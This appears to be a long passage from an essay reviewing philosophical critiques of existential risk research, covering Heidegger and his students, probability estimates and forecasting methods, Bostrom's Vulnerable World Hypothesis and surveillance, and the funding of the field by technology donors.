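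Heidegger thought this outlook would spread until people saw themselves as standing-reserve too, and he took the phrase "human resources" as evidence that this had begun. Because nobody chose the outlook, people can't simply decide to take charge of it. Trying harder to master technology only strengthens it, because the outlook is itself one of mastery. Heidegger feared this more than any weapon, because people might survive every physical danger and still lose the ability to see a river, or one another, as anything but standing-reserve.

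Hecker finds the same outlook in existential risk research. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, so humanity must either perfect its technology or fail. Bringing more and more of nature and human life under control then becomes a moral duty, and the future becomes "a technological optimisation problem". The question of whether people will survive replaces the question of how they should live. Hecker credits researchers with criticising naive optimism about technology, but thinks they respond to the old fear of losing control in the old way, by seeking more control. Hecker concludes that they seem to want to save humanity by "a logic that cannot make sense of this concept".

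This diagnosis fits Bostrom's arithmetic in one way, because a sum over future lives makes people interchangeable. But it doesn't fit in another, because standing-reserve is always for some further use, like coal in a bunker. A totalist values a person's wellbeing for its own sake, and values everything else only because it contributes to wellbeing.

Heidegger is also of little help in an emergency. According to Hecker, Heidegger saw even the wish to save the species as an expression of the will to mastery, and believed that any action taken within the technological outlook would worsen the danger. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth this way would take a great deal of calculation and control, and it would leave the rivers and forests below as they were. Heidegger's theory gives no reason to prefer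 this to doing nothing.

Heidegger's theory also erases moral differences. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, described mechanised agriculture as "essentially the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. Hecker calls the example callous. Schuster and Woods had accused Bostrom of hiding the Holocaust in a graph of world population, but a theory that puts mechanised agriculture and gas chambers in the same category hides it more thoroughly. Schuster and Woods acknowledge Heidegger's fascism and anti-Semitism, and note that many readers turn his ideas against his politics.

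Hecker responds to these problems by turning to two of Heidegger's students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders. Both shared his distrust of technology, but they saw nuclear extinction as a political problem that called for action. Anders thought people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine. A bomber crew can destroy a city in a few minutes, but nobody can picture or mourn a hundred thousand deaths. He also described a "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside machines that seem better made than they are. Hecker applies these ideas to artificial intelligence, which the same people may see as both the greatest threat to humanity and the answer to all its problems. Hecker thinks the question underlying their guesses about what AI might do is whether technology could reproduce human agency and freedom or only replace them.

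Anders is more useful than Heidegger for thinking about risk because he accepts that the danger is real and explains why people react to it so feebly. Bostrom also worried that people were badly prepared for disasters they had never experienced, but he proposed more research. Anders thought people also needed to train their imaginations, and researchers could do this without giving up calculation.

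### Why accept birth, suffering and death?

Ray Brassier, a philosopher who combines the European tradition with Marxism and scientific realism, challenges the defence of finitude. He defends what he calls Prometheanism, the view that people may remake themselves and their world as far as reason allows. He associates Bostrom with a right-wing Prometheanism and wants a left-wing one that would use technology to end scarcity and needless suffering for everyone. He criticises the belief that there is a "fragile equilibrium" between what people are given and what they make, and that disturbing it would be unwise. He asks "what exactly is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death" as facts that nobody can alter.

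Smallpox had been part of human life for thousands of years, and it killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccinators stopped its spread in 1977. In 1900 somebody could have accurately said that it had long been part of the human condition, but that would have been no reason to keep the disease. Existentialists who want to defend some human limits have to give a better reason for keeping them than that they are old.

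Brassier asks why people should not change themselves, and Schuster and Woods give several answers. One is that Brassier is a nihilist who thinks the universe has no purpose, so he cannot say that reason obliges people to change themselves. That is true, but his question does not depend on such an obligation. Another answer is that he leaves the rest of nature at humanity's disposal.

Their best answer is that a technology powerful enough to remake the human condition might also escape human control, and people could then no longer undo their mistakes. Brassier values the ability to revise what is given, so he should not want people to destroy that ability. This argument allows vaccination and rules out a machine that nobody can switch off. However, it is only a reason to protect the power to change course, and gives no reason to value death or illness. Ord, a leading longtermist who wants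 humanity to reflect for a long time before it does anything irreversible, could accept the argument as it stands, so he and the critics are asking for the same precaution on this point.

The critics answer the neglect of nature by turning to Deborah Bird Rose, the anthropologist who wrote about the dingo. Rose calls her position "ecological existentialism". She agrees with earlier existentialists that life has no built-in goal and that no god will put things right. But she sees people as living in a particular place among other species to which they are related, whereas Sartre's generation often imagined the individual as alone in an indifferent universe. In her view, people should keep redefining what it is to be human within these relationships with place and other species, with no promise of rescue or escape.

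Rose's view corrects Brassier and also Heidegger, who described animals as "poor in world". She denies that rescue is guaranteed, but people can still rescue one another and other animals. She was dismayed by the poisoning of dingoes, and farmers who stopped poisoning them would be saving them. Her view is therefore not advice to accept whatever happens, though it could sound like it. An astronomer who searches for dangerous asteroids could agree with her, since the search makes sense only if nobody else is going to protect the planet.

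### Jonas and "all future time"

Hans Jonas was another of Heidegger's students. He was Jewish, left Germany in 1933, and lost his mother at Auschwitz. After the war he rebuilt existential philosophy on biology. He argued that every organism has to keep itself alive, and that in humans this concern for survival evolved into a capacity to take responsibility for others. As Schuster and Woods explain, Jonas concluded that people have a duty to preserve this capacity for moral obligation.

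Jonas worked out the consequences in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Earlier moral philosophers had assumed that the human condition was fixed and that the effects of people's actions were limited in reach. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering made both assumptions untenable. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

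Jonas had thus made human survival a basic duty more than twenty years before Bostrom's essay, without estimating how many people might live. The duty is the same whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10¹⁶, so someone who rejects totalism can still accept it. But Jonas recognised no duty to make people perfect or end all suffering, and he warned that technology was carrying people towards a utopia nobody had asked for. "Only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible", he wrote. In his view, the living should leave their descendants a habitable world and the ability to make their own decisions, and should not permanently settle what those descendants will be.

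An example shows where he and Bostrom disagree. Suppose that building a superintelligence today would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction and would otherwise lead to a good posthuman future. Waiting for better safeguards would cut that risk to one per cent. If nobody ever built it, people would permanently remain as they are and, to keep the example simple, would face no other danger.

| Choice | Chance of extinction | Chance of an "okay outcome" in Bostrom's 2002 scheme | Jonas's likely verdict |
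|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20% | 80% | Wrong |
| Wait, then build | 1% | 99% | Wrong, if the aim is utopia |
| Never build | 0% | 0% | Permissible |

Under maxipok, waiting is preferable, but never building is worse than even the reckless choice, because a permanent plateau counts as a disaster. Jonas would rank the reckless choice last. In practice, both views might lead to the same advice for a very long time. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Jonas also allowed that leaders might stake everything to escape a supreme evil, though never to gain a supreme good. If a superintelligence were the only defence against some worse danger, he would have to consider building it, and his dispute with Bostrom would then be about how dangerous the world is without one.

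Jonas's admirers overlook a weakness in his imperative. He wanted the future world to contain "a mankind worthy of the human name", so somebody would have to decide who was worthy. Wynter's objection to "Man" applies to that phrase at least as well as to "intelligent life".

Schuster and Woods agree with Jonas on most points but reject his claim that there ought to be a habitable world "through all future time". They think that planning for the whole future of the cosmos is a way of denying that extinction is inevitable. For politics, they prefer an arbitrary, medium-length period, such as the hundred thousand years in *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about a nuclear waste storage site in Finland.

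Part of this argument comes from their reading of Brassier, who says that the extinction awaiting all life and matter already cancels the meaning people find in things. He dates the end of matter to "one trillion, trillion, trillion" years from now and writes the figure as 10¹⁷²⁸. The right figure is 10³⁶, since a trillion is 10¹², and he seems to have multiplied the three exponents instead of adding them. This does not affect his reasoning, because he thinks extinction cancels meaning however far away it is. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had already answered arguments of this kind in 1971, when he wrote that if nothing people do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now.

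The critics also reject Brassier's conclusion, partly by casting doubt on his cosmology. They cite scientists who dispute cosmic inflation, but that theory is about the first instant of the universe, and the sun will run out of fuel whether or not it is correct.

Existential risk researchers do not deny that humanity will end either. Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to "premature" extinction, which implies that he does not expect people to last for ever. Jonas's argument does not require this either, just as a doctor's duty not to kill a patient holds even though the patient will die one day. When Jonas writes of "all future time", he means that there will never be a date after which people may ruin the world for those who follow.

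A limit of a hundred thousand years would change Bostrom's calculation. On his other assumptions, the number of future lives falls to a trillion.

10⁵ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹² lives

With the cut-off, the project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million under Bostrom's longer future. It would still be a good project, but it would no longer outrank one certain to save a million people. Because the ranking depends on the cut-off, the critics need a better reason for choosing it than convenience.

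The Finnish engineers planned for a hundred thousand years because the spent fuel will stay dangerous for about that long. This suggests that people should take responsibility for their actions for as long as the effects last. In the case of nuclear waste, this rule supports the timescale that Schuster and Woods prefer, but it supports Jonas on extinction, because the effects of extinction never end.

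## Probabilities, scenarios and the use of fiction

Bostrom multiplies two numbers, and shortening the future shrinks one of them. The other is a probability. "Probability and Speculation", the second chapter of Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*, examines how researchers use probability, and the chapters on either side restate its claims. *Endgame Philosophy* describes a "rhetoric of probability", in which researchers use talk of likelihood to prompt the imagining of utopias and dystopias and do not do the calculations. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* adds that the field has left the difference between the unlikely and the impossible "undertheorized", and that Ord judges the present from the standpoint of an imagined end.

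Schuster and Woods illustrate the rhetoric with Bostrom's 2002 list of "bangs", which he arranges roughly from most to least probable without giving any figures. The third entry is the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it will switch it off. Writing after the arrival of COVID-19, they find it curious that natural pandemics and runaway warming come near the bottom. The pandemic is weak evidence against the ranking, since it came nowhere near killing everyone.

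A ranking without figures can still help someone decide what to study first, but Bostrom's later argument needs more than a ranking. In his 2013 calculation, he stipulated a reduction in risk of one in a hundred million to show how small a reduction would be enough. He did not name a project that would achieve it, or explain how anyone could tell such a project from one that raised the risk by the same amount. The critics' description fits this case because the calculation starts from a probability that Bostrom assumed.

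The difference between unlikely and impossible matters when the stakes are this large, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. Most researchers in the field are Bayesians, who revise their degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Under Bayes' theorem, a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so Bayesians usually reserve zero for contradictions. This rule separates the impossible from the unlikely, but it doesn't determine how small a probability to give a strange story that contains no contradiction.

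In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when scientists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, their argument may itself contain a mistake. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance of disaster is then about one in a million.

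(0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The real figure is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the scientists calculated. The charge of being "undertheorized" is therefore unfair to Ord. But someone has to guess the second and third numbers, and the method tends to give every scenario a minimum probability, however far-fetched it is, which is close to what the critics feared.

Their third claim is about what they call "future anterior logic", after the tense of "will have been". In The Good Robot interview, Woods says that researchers imagine an extinction far in the future and use it to "rewrite the significance of history", including colonial genocide and the wars of the twentieth century. People often judge the present by a future that may never arrive, and this makes sense when they still have a choice to make. Someone may give up smoking at thirty to avoid an illness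 at sixty, but an imagined illness gives nobody a reason to think that past suffering mattered less. Bostrom reaches that conclusion by adding up future lives, so the objection is really to his theory of value.

Schuster and Woods say people should be able to use calculation in assessing existential risks while still criticising the reliance on statistical models.

### Events and processes

Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, also accepts that the dangers are serious and that Bostrom's categories have been useful. But he worries that when people attach a probability to a category of disaster, they tend to picture a single event that either happens or doesn't. In his view, the categories encourage this habit, and people stop looking at how the disaster would come about and how its probability would change along the way.

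He borrows an alternative from Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician and philosopher who wrote *Process and Reality* (1929). Whitehead thought the basic units of the world were happenings, which he called actual occasions, and that a lasting object was a pattern among them. He called a group of connected occasions a "nexus". In these terms, an asteroid strike belongs to a nexus that includes the asteroid's earlier path and the shock waves and tsunamis that follow. Estimating an existential risk then means estimating how likely such a nexus is to be already forming. Reducing the risk requires finding the parts of the nexus and interfering with them.

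Bostrom uses the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a global harm that people can endure. Burton replies that it was endurable only because governments noticed it and agreed, in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, to phase out the chemicals responsible. In 2009 a team of atmospheric scientists simulated a world without that agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. They did not predict extinction, so Burton may overstate the danger. But he is right that nobody could have classified the problem as "endurable" or "terminal" until they knew how governments would respond.

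The example of a famine after a nuclear war shows more clearly what each approach reveals. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war this century. If war occurs, there is a 20 per cent chance that smoke from burning cities ruins harvests worldwide, and if that causes a famine, there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity never recovers.

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000

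On Bostrom's grid this famine is almost certainly endurable, and a researcher might move on to something else.

Anyone following the process would ask what people do while the harvests are failing. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although the economist Amartya Sen estimated that the rice supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. British officials had removed boats and rice from the coast to keep them from an invading army, military spending had driven up prices, and other provinces refused to sell their grain. In a worldwide famine, governments might also close their borders, and some might fight over food with their remaining weapons. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the famine leads to a second and larger war, and a 5 per cent chance that humanity would never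 recover from such a war.

0.1 × 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00031, or about one in 3,200

The risk is now about sixteen times greater, and most of it comes from decisions that people make after the first war. If a treaty on sharing grain cut the chance of the second war to 3 per cent, the total would fall to about one in 20,000. So Burton is right about the categories, because the label "endurable" hid the most dangerous path. But the second calculation also uses probabilities, and without them we could not work out how much the treaty would reduce the risk. Neither calculation shows who would starve. In Bengal, those who starved were mostly landless labourers, fishermen and their families, while the authorities kept supplying food to workers in Calcutta's war industries.

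Burton anticipates the reply that researchers can use probabilities when they compare risks and study processes when they want to intervene. He doubts that anyone can keep these two activities separate for long, because habits of thought are largely unconscious. He may be right, but he offers no evidence from the field. His practical argument is stronger. Bostrom hopes that peace, environmental and human rights movements will take up existential risk, and Burton points out that activists are more likely to do so if researchers treat war and poverty as part of the same problem rather than asking activists to set those concerns aside.

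### Where the numbers come from

Some researchers were already modelling processes when Burton wrote. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had drawn a "fault tree" for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, a diagram that traces the disaster back through the conditions that would have to hold first. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) reviewed this and the other methods then in use. Both worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Beard later wrote the history of the field with Torres.

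They begin by asking what an estimate is for. An insurer needs an accurate one, but a government choosing between two programmes may need to know only which risk is greater. Groups that want to work together may be content with a rough figure they can all accept. An estimate made for one of these purposes can mislead people who use it for another.

Existential risk researchers' basic defence of their probability estimates is that people cannot avoid making them. Defining probability by how often something has happened gives little guidance on human extinction, which has never happened. But governments have to decide how much to spend on watching for asteroids or securing laboratories, and any decision implies some view of the odds. If researchers state their estimates, others can at least dispute them.

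| Method | Main strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | Least arbitrary, especially for natural hazards | There are no past human extinctions to count, and conditions change |
| Modelling causes and their links | Shows where people could intervene | Modellers may leave out a cause or misjudge a link |
| One expert's judgement | Simple, and available for any question | Arbitrary and open to hidden bias |
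| Averaging many experts | Individual errors can cancel out | Shared errors remain |
| Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions | More accurate than a plain average | Nobody can test predictions of extinction |
| Delphi method: experts revise anonymous answers after reading one another's reasons | Copes well with uncertainty and is easy to communicate | Experts may agree and still be wrong |
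| Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes | Reward accuracy and draw on many people | Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out |
| "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction | Training and teamwork reduce common biases | Reliable only up to about a year ahead |

Even the most rigorous of these methods can go wrong in ordinary cases. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield in California between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart, so seismologists expected the next in 1988. It came in 2004. A short record can also make a rare event look impossible. If a disaster has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year, the probability of a century without one is

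0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

and two centuries out of three would give no warning. Extinction adds a further problem, which researchers call the "anthropic shadow". People can only look back on a history that they survived, so their records will understate how often the worst disasters occur.

A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet is used to justify averaging opinions. If each of 101 people independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The theorem therefore helps only if experts are more likely to be right than wrong and reach their views separately. Rowe and Beard doubt that the second condition holds in surveys of AI researchers, who often fill in the forms at the same conferences.

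Rowe and Beard also report two estimates that support Schuster and Woods better than anything in Bostrom's list. Martin Hellman gave a lower figure for the risk of nuclear war than he believed, because he thought more people would take it seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern's widely cited figure for human extinction comes from his 2006 review of climate change. He needed a reason for giving slightly less weight to future generations, and chose the highest rate he thought he could justify, 0.1 per cent a year. Over a century this amounts to nearly a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Readers who saw either number in another report could easily have taken it for a finding. Rowe and Beard recommend that researchers state the purpose of every estimate and explain how they reached it, and that the field make more use of the Delphi method.

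Rowe and Beard published a revised version of their review with James Fox in the journal *Futures* in 2020, and complained that researchers often kept using badly made estimates when better ones were available. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated threats to humanity for months. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent, and the debate did little to narrow the gap. The institute later scored the forecasts that could already be checked, and found no relation between people's accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI was. Rowe and Beard had warned that skill at short-range prediction might not carry over to the long range. If so, picking the forecasters with the best records cannot settle the disagreement.

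### Ord's estimates and the spread of opinion

The best-known estimates are one expert's judgement, which is the least rigorous class in the table. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Most of this comes from a one in ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. He gives engineered pandemics one in thirty, nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and all natural risks together one in ten thousand. He says any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

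In The Good Robot interview, Woods says some people argue that AI has a one in six chance of driving humans extinct this century. That is Ord's figure for all existential risks combined, including catastrophes that people would survive. The mistake is understandable, since AI accounts for most of the total. Dividing only Ord's AI estimate by three would lower the combined risk from about 17 per cent to about 10, while tripling it would raise the combined risk to about 35.

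Experts disagree by much more than a factor of three. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows the results of a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10, a ten-billion-fold difference. Some of the spread may come from experts using different small numbers to mean "no". One may write "one in 100 billion" and another "one in a million". The difference between those two answers matters if somebody multiplies them by 10¹⁶.

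Averaging does not remove the problem. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest answers is about 5 per cent, which is about 50,000 times their geometric mean of one in a million. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by many powers of ten, but a statistician could defend either.

The spread is therefore a good reason to distrust any single figure, including Ord's. It is less clear whether it also undermines the priority that researchers give to these risks. On the expected-value argument, which Greaves also sets out, even a tiny reduction in probability could be very valuable, so the exact figure may hardly matter. One way to test this on the survey's answers is to imagine a project that removes a thousandth of the risk each respondent estimated.

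| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved if the future holds 10¹⁶ people | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 trillion | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 8 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 100 | Fewer than one |

If the gloomiest experts are right, the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify the project. With the probability in the middle row, it is outstanding only for someone who accepts the estimate of future lives. With the probability in the last row, a decent malaria programme would do more good even on Bostrom's assumptions. The priority therefore depends on the probability, and anyone who claims that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else needs some reason to reject the lowest probabilities.

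The wide spread of estimates does not justify ignoring the risk either. Rowe and Beard discuss an estimate that puts the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent a year, such a war would be slightly more likely than not within a decade. They argue that a wide range with a high upper end is itself a reason to pay more attention. Officials might instead conclude that nobody knows anything and turn to a problem with more precise estimates.

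How much weight the highest estimate of a risk deserves depends on how it was reached. Barrett and his colleagues modelled how a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch, and critics can examine each step. The highest answer in a survey may rest on an equally careful argument, or only on a vivid scenario. If a high estimate were enough to justify funding, anyone could claim money by imagining a catastrophe. When estimates vary widely, the sensible response is to fund research that might narrow the range, and precautions that are cheap or useful anyway, before giving the risk priority over known harms.

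### What scenarios and stories can supply

Novelists have long experience of imagining how things could go wrong, which may be much of the work of estimating risk. Schuster and Woods credit Bostrom with being open to "what if" scenarios, but say that philosophers in the field do not want anyone to confuse their work with science fiction. The field has since become more relaxed about the connection, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) includes an account of how speculative fiction influenced the field. In the 1980s, literary scholars who practised "nuclear criticism" had already observed that a total nuclear war existed only in what people wrote about it.

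Burton wants researchers to read much more widely, from the ancient Mesopotamian flood story of Atrahasis to J. G. Ballard's novel *The Drowned World*. He draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who observed that people learn from their mistakes and, over time, learn how to learn. People cannot learn from their own extinction, but stories let them make the mistake in imagination, which Burton calls "error without trial". He also draws on Whitehead's view that a proposition can be valuable without being true, because it leads people to feel and notice something new. He says a flood myth might show the designers of a world government something about power that they had overlooked, though it will not help anyone design a defence against nanotechnology.

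He adds that such reading requires few resources and that, by Bostrom's arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in risk would make it worthwhile. The same arithmetic would justify almost any pastime, so the argument works better as a joke about Bostrom than as a reason to read Ballard.

A more serious difficulty is that good stories distort people's sense of what is likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break of any kind. Adding details makes a scenario easier to believe even though it makes the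 scenario less likely. Novelists need such details, and so do researchers who trace a process as Burton recommends.

Fiction is safer as a source of questions than as evidence. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The following year Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film was not evidence that the danger was real, and specialists had to establish that. Some researchers now propose a similar division of labour, in which one group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe and another quantifies the risks, much as insurance underwriters do.

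That check is easy to skip when the same stories circulate among researchers, companies and politicians. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) argues that speculation about AI feeds academic studies of existential hazards and drives the industry's practices and rhetoric. A risk researcher may therefore pick up a scenario from a company's publicity and present it to the public again with a probability attached.

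## Funding, emergency powers and the AI industry

Existential risk researchers take scenarios from the technology industry, and people who made fortunes in it have paid for much of their research. Critics think this money has affected the field's politics. They accuse researchers of three things, any of which could be true of a researcher without the others: failing to challenge capitalism, encouraging emergency government, and giving AI companies a noble reason to continue their work.

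### Leaving capitalism alone

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods say that the field offers "no substantial critique of capitalism". They argue that capitalism demands endless growth and ever more resources, which must eventually produce an existential crisis. They also complain that researchers support nuclear disarmament without calling for cuts to the military. Schuster and Woods adapt a well-known remark, often credited to the critic Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. They say that researchers find it easier to imagine changing the basic structure of human existence than ending capitalism.

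In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines an invention that raises the income of anyone who uses it but devastates civilisation if half the world does. He guesses that a gain of less than 1 per cent of a year's income might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, that change would protect them only from inventions that paid between 1 and 2 per cent. He therefore doubts that changing people's preferences would help much, short of re-engineering human nature worldwide. He turns to regulation by a global authority, and does not ask whether a different economy would offer smaller rewards for doing damage.

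But the critics have not shown that ending capitalism would make anyone safer. The Soviet Union abolished private industry and still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, ran a large secret biological weapons programme, and drained much of the Aral Sea to grow cotton. Rivalry between states can lead people to build dangerous things even when there is no profit in it.

The complaint is more convincing for AI, because competing private companies are building the most capable systems. Bostrom says in a note that a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Researchers can study how investors and profits affect that choice without judging capitalism as a whole.

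### The urn and the "freedom tag"

Schuster and Woods also object to the phrase "preventive action" in Bostrom's 2002 essay because it reminds them of the case for pre-emptive war. They could have quoted a stronger passage later in the essay, where Bostrom recommends being ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort and says a powerful country might have to violate another's sovereignty without waiting for international agreement. Schuster and Woods fear that once anyone with a grudge against humanity counts as an existential threat, governments will demand mass surveillance and imprisonment to catch such people before they act.

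*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is the fullest statement of the reasoning these critics fear. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. He allows that the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible could count as a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, even though those peoples had not invented them.

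Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but he imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 people worldwide) would then destroy a city, and that no punishment would deter them.

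The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
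- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over ten years.

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance, although one alone could deal with some dangers. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts "freedom officers" to anything suspicious. He also says that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

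The ratio could easily be worse. If a government screened all eight billion people with a test that correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless people, it would wrongly flag about eight million.

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000 innocent suspects

With 8,000 real plotters, that is a thousand innocent people for each one.

Bostrom qualifies the argument heavily. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says his reasoning gives only a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and a few closely monitored suppliers of synthetic DNA. Critics sometimes omit these qualifications. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) says the freedom officers order pre-emptive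 strikes by drones or police, but in Bostrom's text they send a drone or a police unit "to investigate further".

Even with these qualifications, Bostrom's own principles create a problem. Humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its population, but perhaps not from a world government that watched everyone all the time. His 2002 essay counts a permanent tyranny of that kind as an existential disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a surveillance system would remove a 10 per cent chance of devastation but create a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Under maxipok, the system would be worth having only if more than one in ten such devastations led to extinction or permanent ruin.

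0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Bostrom set the threshold low because he thought even people suspicious of surveillance would accept it to prevent destruction on that scale. That may be true of people thinking about their own lifetimes, but someone who gives priority to the long-run future should be harder to persuade.

He also argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance and keep it on standby, since a black ball could give them only hours or days of warning. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. The critics' objection is strongest here. The danger from the surveillance system would begin once officials had built it, whereas the invention it guarded against might never come. (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call harm that comes from efforts to prevent a catastrophe "response risk".)

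Schuster proposes consulting the people affected. In The Good Robot interview, he recalls a lecture in which a well-known scholar of existential risk discussed making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet, without mentioning consulting the people who live near them, many of whom are Indigenous islanders. A legislature can debate rules for DNA suppliers and later repeal them, but people under constant surveillance might find it hard to organise against the surveillance.

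### Who pays for the research

In the same interview, Woods says tech billionaires have put millions of dollars into the field, and that studying it can teach people about "the ideology of Silicon Valley". Crary (2026) gives some details in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. The institute received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Tallinn has funded research on the dangers of AI and has also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies building it.

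The source of its funding does not make the research wrong, because the evidence for a claim is the same whoever paid to collect it. A private donor and a private foundation paid for the podcast on which Woods made his complaint, and that is no reason to reject what he said. Authoritarian reasoning can also appear in work done without a billionaire's money. Bostrom credits the European Research Council, a public body, with funding *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

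A funder can still influence which claims researchers investigate. From 1954 American tobacco companies paid for studies of lung cancer through an organisation they had set up. Some of that work was sound, but it drew attention away from smoking and towards heredity, viruses and other possible causes. A reader who checked each study separately could have missed this bias in the choice of topics.

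This field shows signs of a similar pressure, and of resistance to it. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) opens with Tallinn's remark in late 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". Less than two years later, Kemp, who worked at the Cambridge centre Tallinn had helped to found, led the study *Climate Endgame*, which urged researchers to take catastrophic warming more seriously. Tallinn's money did not prevent that work. But Cremer has written that when she and Kemp prepared their critique of the field, senior scholars told them privately that researchers who criticised leading effective altruists could lose their funding. If people kept quiet for that reason, the published record would not show it.

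The numbers that support a funder's preferences also deserve checking. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present* picks out a calculation in which Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill compare AI safety with mosquito nets. They assume 10²⁴ future lives, a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and a billion dollars of spending that would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. For every $100, this gives

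10²⁴ × 0.001 × 0.01 × (100 ÷ 10⁹) = 10¹² lives

or a trillion lives. (Umbau gives the chance of catastrophe as 0.001 per cent, which would make the answer ten billion.) A net costs a few dollars, and researchers have tested nets in randomised trials. Nobody has tested whether a billion dollars would prevent one AI catastrophe in a hundred, and the people best placed to estimate it often work for organisations that would receive the money.

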